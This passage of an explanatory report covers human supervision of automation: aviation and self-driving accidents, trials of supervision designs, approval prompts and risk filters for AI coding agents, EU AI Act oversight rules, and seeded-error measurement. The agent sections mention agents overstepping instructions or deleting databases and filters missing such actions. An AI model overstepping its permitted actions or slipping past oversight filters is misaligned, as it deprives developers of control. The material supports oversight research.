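On 20 August 2008, the crew of a Spanair MD-82 tried to take off from Madrid without extending the flaps and slats, the movable parts of the wing that provide extra lift at low speed. An automated alarm, intended as a final safeguard against this error, should have sounded when they began the take-off but did not. The aircraft stalled and crashed after about ten seconds in the air, killing 154 of the 172 people on board.

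Spain's accident investigation commission (CIAIAC) describes a badly disrupted departure in *Accident involving a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 (MD-82) aircraft, registration EC-HFP* (2011). The crew had set the flaps correctly and taxied to the runway once, but turned back because a temperature probe was overheating. Technicians disconnected the probe's heater, and the crew prepared the aircraft a second time, more than an hour late.

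After starting the engines, the first officer read out eight of the nine items on a checklist. Before he could read the ninth, the flaps and slats, the captain asked him to request permission to taxi. The pilots then left out a briefing in which they should have reviewed the flap setting. As the aircraft turned onto the runway, the first officer recited the final items and gave the flap setting as "eleven", although the flight recorder shows that the flaps were at zero. The captain should have been checking these answers against the instruments, but was lining the aircraft up with the runway.

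The voice recording gives good evidence of fragmented attention. The captain's request interrupted the checklist just before the flaps item, and laboratory studies show that interruptions can make people skip steps. First officers at Spanair normally set the flaps when the captain called for them, but this captain made no such call. According to the memory for goals theory, the earlier taxi could have made matters worse, since both pilots had a real memory of setting the flaps that day. CIAIAC also cites time pressure, the first officer's repeated worry about whether the automatic throttle would work, and conversation with a colleague in the spare cockpit seat, some of it unrelated to the flight.

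CIAIAC attributes the false "eleven" to expectation bias, in which people see what they are used to seeing. This resembles the "looking but not seeing" of some of the Berlin students. But the recording can't show whether the first officer looked at the indicator and misread it or never looked.

There is much less evidence that the pilots trusted the alarm too much. All their missed checks came before it was due to sound, and nothing CIAIAC cites from the recording shows that they were counting on it. CIAIAC infers that the alarm's silence left them convinced that the flaps were out, which would help explain why the first officer asked about an engine failure when the aircraft stalled, but this inference concerns only the last few seconds. CIAIAC never reliably established why the alarm failed. After a similar accident in Detroit in 1987, the manufacturer had recommended testing the alarm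 before every flight, but Spanair's checklists required a test only before the first flight of the day. If anyone relied on the alarm too heavily, the evidence points more to the people who wrote the checklists than to the crew.

### The Uber test vehicle in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental self-driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) combines the system's logs with video of the operator.

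The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded the history of her movements with each change. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It identified the collision risk only 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for a second to filter out false alarms and let the operator act. By then it could not prevent the collision, and it was designed not to use emergency braking only to make a collision less severe. Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the experimental system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movements.

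While the car was moving on public roads, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. The last of these glances began six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

The operator told investigators that her own phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet, on which operators recorded unusual events. The tablet's log shows no input for the last 19 minutes. Video from before the trip shows her putting a phone at the bottom of the console, where the camera couldn't see it, and her account streamed a television show throughout the drive. This evidence strongly suggests but does not prove that she was watching the show.

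The reason for the operator's distraction is less certain. The NTSB called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". She had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving, which gave her plenty of time to learn that it usually worked. But nobody measured how much she trusted it, and boredom or a habit of using her phone in any car could have produced the same evidence. The show began streaming a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so the system's performance that evening can't have prompted her to start it. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and she took control within three seconds. She may have expected another alert if she had to take over again.

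Uber had weakened its protection against such lapses. In autumn 2017, it removed the second operator, who had sat in the passenger seat and recorded events, and gave that job to the remaining operator, who was also supposed to watch the road. It had cameras pointing at its operators but seldom reviewed the videos. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it did find 18 operators breaking its rule against phones, of whom it dismissed nine and retrained nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

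The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Uber later restored the second operator, kept the Volvo's emergency braking on and began monitoring operators' attention as they drove. The NTSB also recommended that Uber finish setting up a formal safety management system, and closed that recommendation in April 2024, according to its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

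### Does "complacency" explain anything?

In *Death By Uber 4*, Green criticises the NTSB for treating the operator as the cause and Uber as only a contributor. Green argues that 72 routine trips round the same route inevitably wore down the operator's vigilance, and considers "automation complacency" a folk-psychology concept that places the fault in a person's mind.

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel had made a broader version of this criticism in 2004, arguing that terms such as complacency replace one label with another without breaking the problem down into more specific, measurable parts. The explanation can then become circular. Complacency would explain why the Eastern pilots failed to watch the altimeter, and their failure to watch it would be the evidence that they were complacent. No observation could prove such an explanation wrong, and it fits almost any accident involving automation.

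Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers can measure trust in automation, and related concepts such as mental workload, separately from the performance these concepts are supposed to explain. On this view, researchers can use the concept of complacency to make predictions that could turn out to be false. One such prediction is that people will miss more of a reliable system's failures when they also have other tasks, as Parasuraman's group had found in 1993.

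Some predictions about complacency have failed, such as the Berlin group's expectation that a longer run of correct diagnoses would lead to more errors. This failure is evidence against one account of how complacency develops, but it is also evidence that the concept can be tested.

The reply works better for experiments than for accidents, though, because an experimenter can compare people whose automation had a good record with people whose automation did not, while an investigator has only one crew. To conclude that the autopilot's reliability made the Eastern pilots complacent, the NTSB would have needed to know what the crew would have done with an autopilot they had often seen fail.

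The Tempe video partly answers Dekker and Hollnagel's objection because it measures the operator's checking separately from the outcome. On the first lap of the route, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. That was far too little checking for an experimental system that could kill a pedestrian, and it would have been too little even if nobody had been hurt. She was therefore complacent, but the video doesn't show whether the system's good record was the reason. To make that link, the NTSB relied on general research, including a paper in which Moray and Inagaki warned against inferring complacency from missed signals.

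The reason affects which remedy an organisation should choose. If the Eastern pilots were overconfident, experience of autopilot failures might have helped them. If they didn't know that a push on the wheel could cancel the altitude function, they needed training or a more obvious warning. A reminder to be vigilant would not have fixed either problem.

### Hindsight and the accidents that didn't happen

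Investigators know the outcome, so the important signals stand out to them. In the timeline of the Eastern flight, the half-second chord looks like an obvious warning, and the green light looks trivial because the NTSB found that its only fault was two burnt-out bulbs. But the crew had to allow for the possibility that the nose wheel would collapse on landing. Their concern was reasonable, although they should have kept someone watching the instruments.

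Investigators also see very few of the occasions when people make the same mistakes. In May 2005, the crew of a Boeing 737 took off from Washington without setting the flaps. Their take-off warning also failed to sound, because a circuit breaker had tripped. The first officer noticed the problem at about 100 feet and extended the flaps, and the crew regained control. CIAIAC knew of the flight from a NASA database of incident reports. If the operator in Tempe had finished the shift safely, no accident record would have included the 26.5-second glance.

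A hypothetical example shows how this selection can mislead. Suppose complacency and fragmented attention each occur on one shift in ten, independently, and each multiplies the risk of an accident by ten. Both would be present on 1% of shifts but in about 28% of accidents. Someone who read only accident reports would think the combination far more common than it is, and might wrongly conclude that one failure tends to cause the other.

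These investigations are good evidence of how complacency and fragmented attention can combine. On the Eastern flight, switching on the autopilot freed both pilots to work on the light, which kept them from noticing that the autopilot was no longer holding the altitude. This could have happened whether or not they trusted the automation too much. In Tempe, the self-driving system also left the operator free to look away, but she apparently chose the distraction herself. At Madrid, interruptions and haste disrupted the crew's checks, and the alarm that should have warned them of the resulting error failed without anyone knowing.

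Measuring how often operators' attention lapses requires data from ordinary shifts. Uber had cameras trained on its operators and could have reviewed a random sample of trips, but its managers usually looked at the videos only after someone had reported a possible violation.

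## Trials of ways to design supervision

After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second operator back in its test cars and began monitoring operators' attention as they drove. Both measures are meant to counter a drop in how often operators check the automation, and researchers have tested versions of each. Researchers have also tested ways to protect people from interruptions. The two kinds of measure can conflict, because a reminder to check is an interruption.

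### Handing control back

People may monitor an automated task better if they have recently done it by hand. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in a flight simulation with three 30-minute sessions (*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, 1996). Participants tracked a target and managed fuel while a computer monitored the engine gauges. In one group, everyone took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only participants who had missed too many of the computer's failures did so. The control groups never took over the gauges.

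All the groups caught few failures in the first 40 minutes. After the computer took over the gauges again, both groups that had done a spell of manual work caught significantly more of its failures. Unlike the early failure in the Berlin experiment, ten minutes of manual work gave participants no new information about how often the computer went wrong, but it may have helped by reviving their habit of looking at the gauges. The experiment ended within 40 minutes of the manual spell, so it can't show how often an organisation would have to repeat one.

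People also lose the automation's help during periods of manual control. In the first of several experiments in *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, 80 students flew a simulated aircraft with or without an aid that announced events. The aid failed to announce six events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of these, compared with 0.2 for students without it. But students with the aid responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall (89 compared with 84).

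*How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which control switched between person and machine every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. People performed better with the shorter cycles but had to work harder. The experimenters concluded that very short cycles disrupt performance when people have several tasks.

In a driving simulator study that Cabrall and colleagues also review, the car handed control back either on a fixed schedule or after the driver had looked away from the road for a certain time. Drivers controlled the car better when the handover was predictable. Inattentive drivers may most need to take over, but they are also the least ready.

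### Judging before seeing the answer

A reviewer who sees an AI's answer first may look only for reasons to agree with it. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways to prevent this in a 2021 experiment in which 199 people chose ingredient swaps to reduce a meal's carbohydrates. Some participants had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Participants relied on wrong suggestions significantly less with these designs than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

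Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. These designs were also more helpful to people who enjoy effortful thinking, so they may be least helpful to the reviewers an employer is most worried about. Mitchell and colleagues treat users' dislike of such designs as an obstacle to adoption. A company that sells an AI product has little reason to add a feature its customers find annoying.

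A gentler approach is to show people the AI's answer with a partial explanation that they have to complete themselves. Sander de Jong and colleagues reported in 2025 that this reduced over-reliance. But in the heart-sound trial, physicians who judged before seeing the AI's answer did no better than those who saw it straight away. Judging first makes people think about the case without improving their ability to get it right.

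Forming an independent judgement also takes time on every case, even when the AI is right. In the earlier example, a four-minute check was worthwhile if more than one output in 60 was wrong. If an independent judgement takes ten minutes and finds the same share of errors, it is worthwhile only if more than one output in 24 is wrong. For a long program or report, the reviewer would have to do most of the work that the AI was supposed to save.

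### Accountability and warnings

If reviewers skim because somebody else will deal with the damage, holding them accountable for their decisions should help. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment in which 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task, with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less accurate aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable.

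The results were less encouraging with professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that making airline pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in a simulator. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more, regardless of what the experimenters had told them, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with. The experimenters may have had little effect because pilots already answer for their passengers' lives, whereas students start with almost no accountability.

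Skitka's second experiment, with 144 students, compared three kinds of instruction. The first group was told that they could check the aid's directions against the gauges and map, which were always right. The second was told that they had to check. The third was told that people tend to over-rely on such aids, and was taught what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. Each student or crew then had six chances to make each type of error.

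| Instruction | Wrong directions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can check | 3.84 |
| You must check | 3.31 |
| You must check, and here is how people go wrong | 2.59 |

Only the third kind of instruction made a significant difference, and students who received it still followed 43% of the wrong directions. The instruction did not reduce omission errors. A likely reason is that a wrong direction gives the student something to check, while an event that the aid misses gives no cue. To catch such an event, the student has to keep looking at the gauges, and knowing about omission errors doesn't make that easier.

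For half the participants, the aid added the word "Verify" to every direction. This had no effect on either type of error. The word appeared with both correct and incorrect directions, so it didn't help people decide which ones to doubt.

### A second person

The same experiment tested whether two people supervise better than one. Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, as a pilot and a co-pilot who were both responsible for monitoring. Skitka found that pairs made no fewer omission or commission errors than individuals.

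On average, participants missed 31% of the events that the aid failed to announce. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss an event about 10% of the time. Pairs missed far more than that, so something must have kept the second person from checking independently.

The co-pilot also had a sheet of multiplication problems to do, and competing tasks reduce monitoring. The two students shared an aid, which may have led both to stop looking at the same time. People may also make less effort when they share responsibility. Skitka cites an experiment in which people working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors detecting brief flashes as people working alone.

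A second reviewer may still help despite this result. Uber's second operator took over recording events, which gave the first fewer reasons to look down. That could help even if the second operator never noticed a hazard. An organisation that wants two real checks would do better to have the reviewers work separately, without seeing each other's decisions, and give neither a competing task. Skitka's experiment did not test this arrangement.

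### Reminders in cars

Carmakers rely on reminders to keep drivers watching the road. Cabrall and colleagues compared the systems on sale in about 2017. Most measured attention by how the driver handled the car, such as whether they were holding the steering wheel. Only Cadillac's used a camera pointed at the driver. Tesla's had the most stages of warning. The approximate timings below come from owners' videos.

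| Seconds after the first message | What the Tesla did |
|---|---|
| 0 | Displayed "Hold Steering Wheel" |
| 2 | Pulsed the border of the instrument display |
| 15 | Beeped twice |
| 25 | Beeped four times |
| 30 | Disabled automatic steering for the rest of the drive and began to slow down |
| 37 | Turned on the hazard lights |

The early warnings were silent, so a driver looking at a phone might not notice them. The first beep came about 15 seconds after the first message, and at 110 km/h the car would travel about 460 metres in that time. The Tempe operator's final long glance away from the road lasted five seconds.

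Drivers also adapt to reminders by learning to touch the wheel, which is what the car can detect. Mueller and colleagues followed 14 Autopilot users for a month, during which the drivers received almost 3,900 reminders and let only 72 escalate. They usually nudged the wheel within a few seconds, and escalations became much rarer after the first week. But as the month went on, the drivers looked away from the road more around the reminders.

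A camera check would be harder to pass, because the driver would have to look up. But some of the Berlin students looked straight at a reading without taking it in. In *Trust in automation and the consequences of reliance on monitoring checks*, Cotter (2023) tested checks designed to hold people's attention while they used an automated system, and found mixed results.

Some researchers would rather eliminate the supervisory role than try to support it. Victoria Banks and colleagues, quoted by Cabrall and colleagues, watched people drive a Tesla with Autopilot and argued in 2018 that a car should either have a human driver or not need one. But fewer than one in 20 of the influential studies that Cabrall and colleagues surveyed recommended avoiding the supervisory role.

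### Choosing when to interrupt

A designer who wants to reduce fragmentation first has to settle who decides when an interruption happens. Daniel McFarlane compared four methods of deciding this in an experiment published in 2002. People caught falling figures in a computer game while a matching task repeatedly interrupted them. Each method corresponds to a way an AI agent might ask for approval.

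| Method | When the interruption comes | Counterpart for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | At once | A permission prompt that stops the work |
| Negotiated | When the person accepts it | A notification to open later |
| Mediated | When software judges the person to be free | A prompt held back until the developer stops typing |
| Scheduled | At fixed times | A batch of requests every hour |

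No method was best at everything. People played the game well when they could negotiate when to be interrupted, but they did not always handle the matching task promptly. Immediate interruptions got a quick response but disrupted the game more. McFarlane therefore favoured negotiation unless a small delay would be serious.

An alarm in a power plant may be too urgent for the operator to choose when to respond, while most of an agent's requests can wait a few minutes. But McFarlane's matching task was only a distraction from the game, whereas answering an approval request is part of supervision. A developer who can postpone a request may also put off thinking about it until a long queue has built up.

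### Keeping interruptions out

Since 1981, US regulations have tried to protect airline crews' attention by banning non-essential tasks and conversation during taxiing, take-off, landing and most other flying below 10,000 feet. The sterile cockpit rule, as it is known, came from accident investigations rather than a trial, so there is no estimate of how many errors it prevents.

The two airline accidents in the previous section suggest that a ban on non-essential talk does not prevent distraction by necessary tasks that arrive at a bad moment. The ban would have ruled out the Madrid crew's conversation about matters unrelated to the flight. But the captain's request for permission to taxi, which interrupted the checklist, was an essential part of the job, as was the Eastern crew's work on the landing-gear light.

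Hospitals have borrowed the idea for medication rounds, where it has been tested in trials. In one published in 2017, Westbrook's group randomly assigned four wards to a "do not interrupt" programme and four to carry on as usual. Nurses in the programme wore vests marked with a request not to interrupt them, and staff and patients received explanations and reminders. The programme reduced interruptions unrelated to the medicines by about 15 per 100 doses compared with the other wards.

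That reduction is real but would probably prevent few errors. In Westbrook's earlier study, each interruption was associated with 12.7% more clinical errors. If interruptions caused all of that increase, removing 15 interruptions per 100 doses would cut clinical errors by about 2%. Nurses made roughly 30 clinical errors per 100 uninterrupted doses, so the programme would prevent about one error per 175 doses. Nurses found the vests hot and cumbersome, and fewer than half of survey respondents wanted the programme to become hospital policy.

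The estimate is crude because an interruption during a difficult calculation probably does more harm than one between patients. A programme that targeted only the riskiest moments might achieve more with less inconvenience. Magdalena Raban and Westbrook reviewed earlier trials in 2014 and found weak evidence that programmes to limit interruptions reduce them, and very little evidence that they reduce errors.

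### Finding one's place again

When interruptions are unavoidable, a display can help people recover from them. A reviewer reading a document mainly needs a marker showing where they stopped. An operator watching a running process also needs to know what changed during the interruption.

Scott, Mercier and colleagues built a display for people supervising four simulated drones (*Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*). A timeline marked events such as a new threat or a drone's change of route. Clicking a mark showed the map as it was at that moment, and one version could also replay a period at about ten times normal speed.

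Nine students each supervised the drones for 35 minutes. Six times, they had to go to another room and spend about two minutes finding places on an online map. Students with either version of the display detected 90% of the events that had happened while they were away, compared with 75% for students without it. They did not recover significantly faster. With only three students in each condition, the difference in detection could easily be due to chance.

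The students found the timeline cluttered. Those who had it usually read both the timeline and the ordinary message list before acting, which took time when the change was simple. Scott and colleagues recommend marking only events that matter to the operator's goals. They also cite a 2005 study by Mark St. John and colleagues, in which a plain list of events helped people more than a video replay did, perhaps because people had to watch the replay to find anything.

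The same applies to a developer who returns to an agent after a phone call. A short list of files deleted, data sent and plans changed would be quicker to check than a full recording of the agent's work. The list would have to come from a record of what the agent did, because the agent's own summary might leave out a mistake.

### Prompts that interrupt

Most measures meant to keep supervisors checking require their attention at a moment they did not choose. A handover stops whatever the driver is doing, and an approval request makes a developer leave one piece of work to judge another. Wu and colleagues describe a dilemma for coding agents, in which asking a question interrupts the developer, but carrying on with a wrong assumption may create work that needs repair later.

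A developer loses little time to a single approval request. The students in Powers's experiment took 8.6 seconds to resume after an interruption in the middle of a step. At that rate, a developer who gets 100 requests a day would spend about 14 minutes resuming work. The greater danger is that the developer loses their place, either in their own work or in a review of the agent's earlier work. More requests could therefore reduce the catch rate in two ways, by making each request seem routine and by disrupting other checks.

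Automatic approval removes the checks along with the interruptions, while batching keeps the checks but delays them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all the changes together, so the reviewer can judge related actions side by side. This works well for code because nobody has to use it until someone has reviewed it.

Batch review works much less well for actions. If the agent deletes a database at ten o'clock and the developer reviews the batch at eleven, the review is too late to prevent the damage. The agent could hold every risky action until eleven, but it may then sit idle, and developers who want the work finished will be tempted to turn the restriction off. Developers may also give each request less attention in a batch of 60 than in 60 separate prompts. McFarlane's experiment doesn't show whether this happens, because its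 matching tasks contained no rare and dangerous item for people to miss.

### Proposals for AI agents

The most direct attempt to escape the dilemma is approval by risk, in which the agent asks the developer to approve only the actions that a filter marks as dangerous. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the filter marks 20 of the 1,000, including the dangerous one 80% of the time. The developer then gets 20 requests instead of 1,000, and on average 4% of them are dangerous instead of 0.1%.

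At the break-even rate of 1.67% from the earlier example, a developer who sensibly ignored 1,000 unfiltered requests would have good reason to read the 20 filtered ones. The filter therefore reduces interruptions and makes each check more worthwhile, but it lets 20% of dangerous actions go ahead with no human check.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how often people stop dangerous commands when they review every request. In Anthropic's coding study, testers stopped the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. If a filter forwards 80% of dangerous commands to people, they need to stop only 17% of those to match that rate. If they stopped half, the overall catch rate would be 40%.

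Anthropic has tested the automated filter that replaced most permission prompts in Claude Code. In results from March 2026, the filter missed 17% of 52 actions from real use in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. The test didn't measure whether developers read rare requests more carefully than frequent ones, and the argument for approval by risk also depends on this. People may also take the absence of a request as proof that an action was safe, as some programmers did with the automatic check on their code.

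Designers also have to decide which actions count as risky. Developers' habits are a poor guide, since the respondents in Wu and colleagues' survey were most relaxed about connections to outside services, which can carry private data out of a company. Mitchell and colleagues propose listing in advance the actions an agent may take without approval. Such a list is easier to inspect than a filter's judgement, but the people who write it can't anticipate every harmful combination of permitted actions.

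A preview would show what an action will do before the developer approves it. For example, the developer might see that it will delete 412 files, 30 of which have no backup, instead of a command full of abbreviations. This should make checks quicker and more likely to succeed, but the evidence is indirect. Developers who compared versions of the code line by line were less likely to approve some risky actions without proper checking, but they may already have been more careful. In the chest X-ray experiment, a card explaining what to look for only slightly reduced the share of wrong advice that people accepted without a recorded check. A preview can also be wrong or incomplete, so the developer would have to supervise it too.

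Reversible actions need less approval because their mistakes do less damage. If a mistake takes 30 minutes to undo instead of 300, the four-minute check in the example is worthwhile only when more than one output in six is wrong. At lower error rates, letting the agent proceed would be reasonable rather than complacent. But someone still has to notice the mistake in time, and some effects cannot be undone, such as a customer reading an email or a password being disclosed to a stranger.

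When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents whose actions are bounded, observable or reversible. These responses are evidence of demand, but they don't show whether such agents would lead to fewer missed errors. If reversibility persuades developers to grant more autonomy, they may also extend it to actions that can't be undone.

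Limits on reviewers' workload address both failures without adding prompts. A reviewer who needs 12 minutes to check a draft properly can check at most 40 in an eight-hour day. A manager who sends 120 leaves four minutes for each, even if the instructions call for thorough review. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, shifts for long-running work, and an end to targets that reward reviewers for volume. Breaks have the best support because they restored detection in Mackworth's observers, but those observers were watching a dial rather than reviewing an agent's plans.

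In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists experienced an excessive workload. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Others looked for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrated on borderline grades, and some picked answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade. Focusing on typical weaknesses or borderline grades directs attention to likely errors, but picking easy answers could leave the hardest ones unchecked. The workshops produced ideas for better displays but did not measure whether those ideas helped people find more errors.

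Some supervision need not happen in real time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the person who can stop a single output from developers who look for patterns over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system. The slower oversight doesn't interrupt anyone's work and can reveal a problem too gradual to show in any one case. It can't prevent the first harm to a patient or a database, so irreversible actions still need approval.

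Mitchell and colleagues present most of these measures as proposals and call for researchers to evaluate them. Trials so far have mostly tested one part at a time, such as the filter without the developer. A useful trial would give developers the same agent and the same dangerous actions under different approval schemes, then count the dangerous actions they stopped and the mistakes they made in their other work.

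### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include systems for listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and grading students, so the system in Faas and colleagues' workshops would probably count if a university used it for real exams. General coding agents usually don't fall into this category.

Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, particularly when the system gives recommendations for people to act on. A separate article requires organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary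 competence, training and authority, and to support them.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, since teaching students about it did not reduce their omission errors in Skitka's study. Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. It also does not mention interruptions, although an overseer who is constantly called away by colleagues can hardly oversee a system effectively.

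For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the article also requires at least two competent people to verify an identification separately before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for policing and border control. Separate verification is important because Skitka's pairs worked side by side and did no better than individuals.

The Act originally applied these requirements to the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone that date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

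## Measuring whether supervision works

An organisation can appoint human overseers, as the AI Act requires, without knowing whether they catch anything. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025) warned that merely including a human is unlikely to prevent a system from causing harm. Langer, Lazar and Baum noted that standards for testing compliance with the oversight rules were still under development. Meanwhile, organisations tend to use figures they already have, such as approval rates, reviewers' confidence and time spent.

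An approval rate alone does not show whether a reviewer catches errors. Suppose 30 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and the reviewer approves 970. The reviewer may have rejected exactly the 30 wrong outputs, or may have rejected 30 correct ones and approved every wrong one. A 99% approval rate would mean the reviewer missed at least 20 errors, but only someone who knows how many outputs are wrong could tell.

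Confidence is also a poor measure of effective oversight. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment were almost as confident after missing a defect as after fixing one. Time logs have another flaw, because a document may stay open while the reviewer answers the phone, so an interruption can make a review look more thorough.

Counting errors discovered later leaves out those that nobody finds. The lack of a known right answer is also a legal problem. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), expert testimony is for now the only workable way to prove that automation bias affected a decision.

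### Seeded errors at airports

Seeded errors avoid this difficulty because the organisation knows where they are. Many airports use a version called threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The system records the projections that screeners miss, and when a screener presses the alarm button, it reveals whether the threat was a projection. In the United States, TSA's *Threat Image Projection* describes using the results to assess individual officers and shape their training.

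In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners. The screeners caught 79% of these attempts. Screeners who were better at detecting projections were also better at detecting real items. A screener who scored one standard deviation higher on projections had about 46% higher odds of passing a covert test.

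Screeners caught a larger share of projections than of real items, so projection scores can overstate the share of real threats a screener would catch. The scores are more useful for comparing screeners or tracking changes over time.

Even comparing screeners takes a lot of data. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than chance. A common minimum is 0.7 for comparing groups and 0.8 for decisions that affect individuals. In the first half-year, a screener had to see 93 projections for a reliability of 0.7 and 159 for 0.8. By the last half-year, these numbers had risen to 189 and 324, because so many screeners scored near the maximum that it was hard to tell them apart.

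Most offices would struggle to collect data on 100 seeded errors for one reviewer. A reviewer who reads 20 documents a day, 3% of which contain a seeded error, would need more than 160 working days to see that many.

### Fake-looking seeds and extra work

Seeds work poorly if they look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or showed an unlikely situation. These problems affected 65% of projections onto loose items in trays but 8% of those onto bags. Screeners had mentioned, for example, a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. People who learn to recognise such images may start searching for signs of a fake instead of for weapons.

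Reviewers can also come to recognize the seeds. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, detection of projections improved over the four years, but it's unclear from the data whether screeners became more skilled or just remembered the images. The two image libraries contained about 500 threats, each shown from four angles. If the airport replaced a tenth of the threats each year, the minimum it reported, an average screener who stayed all four years would have seen each threat about four times.

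Designers of other tests face the same problem. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) points out that once a test question circulates among candidates, it no longer measures what it did before. Test designers therefore limit how often each question appears. An employer would likewise need a steady supply of new seeds and would have to stop reviewers from sharing them with colleagues.

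Seeds create work for reviewers too. A screener who detects a projection has to inspect the bag again without it. If checking a document takes four minutes, 50 seeded documents take more than three hours. Someone must also remove every seed that a reviewer approves, so that the error doesn't end up in a patient's record or a company's software.

Planting an error that is definitely wrong is also hard. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) changed 34 of the scores that an AI had given to teaching videos, each by at least two points on a five-point scale. They later discarded eight of the changes, for example because viewers could not verify the error from the video. Twelve experts saw the AI's scores after rating the videos themselves. They knew that the AI could be wrong but not that anyone had altered its scores.

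The experts disagreed with 44% of the altered scores and with 10% of the scores that were about right. They caught 29% of the two-point errors but 55% of the four-point errors. An organisation could therefore raise its measured catch rate by planting errors that are easier to spot. To get a meaningful figure, it should base the planted errors on ones the system has made, though these will underrepresent the kinds that reviewers usually miss.

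Dong and colleagues also found that experts seldom changed their own ratings after spotting a wrong score. This was often the right response, because the experts had formed those ratings before they saw the AI's. At work, an AI's output usually stands unless the reviewer stops or corrects it, so an employer should count an error as caught only if the reviewer does so.

Seeding also changes the behaviour it measures. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and airports use projections partly to make threats more common and keep screeners motivated. The catch rate will probably fall if seeding stops. But Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only see projected threats may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no projection. They recommend continuing covert tests partly for this reason. For AI output, the equivalent would be occasional seeds with no immediate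 feedback.

### What 35 out of 50 means

If reviewers catch 35 of 50 seeded errors, their measured catch rate is 70%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 81%, so they could plausibly be missing anywhere from a fifth to almost half of such errors. Narrowing the margin to about five percentage points either way would take roughly 320 seeded errors.

A colleague who catches 40 of 50 may be no better, because a gap of five errors could easily arise by chance. Small teams will usually learn more by pooling everyone's results to see whether a change in procedure helped. The interval accounts only for chance, however. If the seeded errors are easier to catch than real ones, the results will overstate the share of real errors that people catch, and planting more seeds will narrow the interval without correcting the overestimate.

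### Poor judgement or readiness to accept

A reviewer who rejects everything will catch every seeded error, so to judge reviewers an organisation also needs the false-alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that a reviewer rejects. Airports often lack this figure. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the system counted rejected bags but did not separate false alarms from bags stopped for other reasons, such as too much liquid.

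Signal detection theory combines the two rates to separate how well people tell good from bad from how readily they say "bad". Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to the supervision of AI. If H is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer rejects and F is the share of correct outputs that they reject, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

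where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). A higher d′ means that the reviewer discriminates better between right and wrong outputs. A higher c means that they need more evidence before they reject something. The reviewers below are invented.

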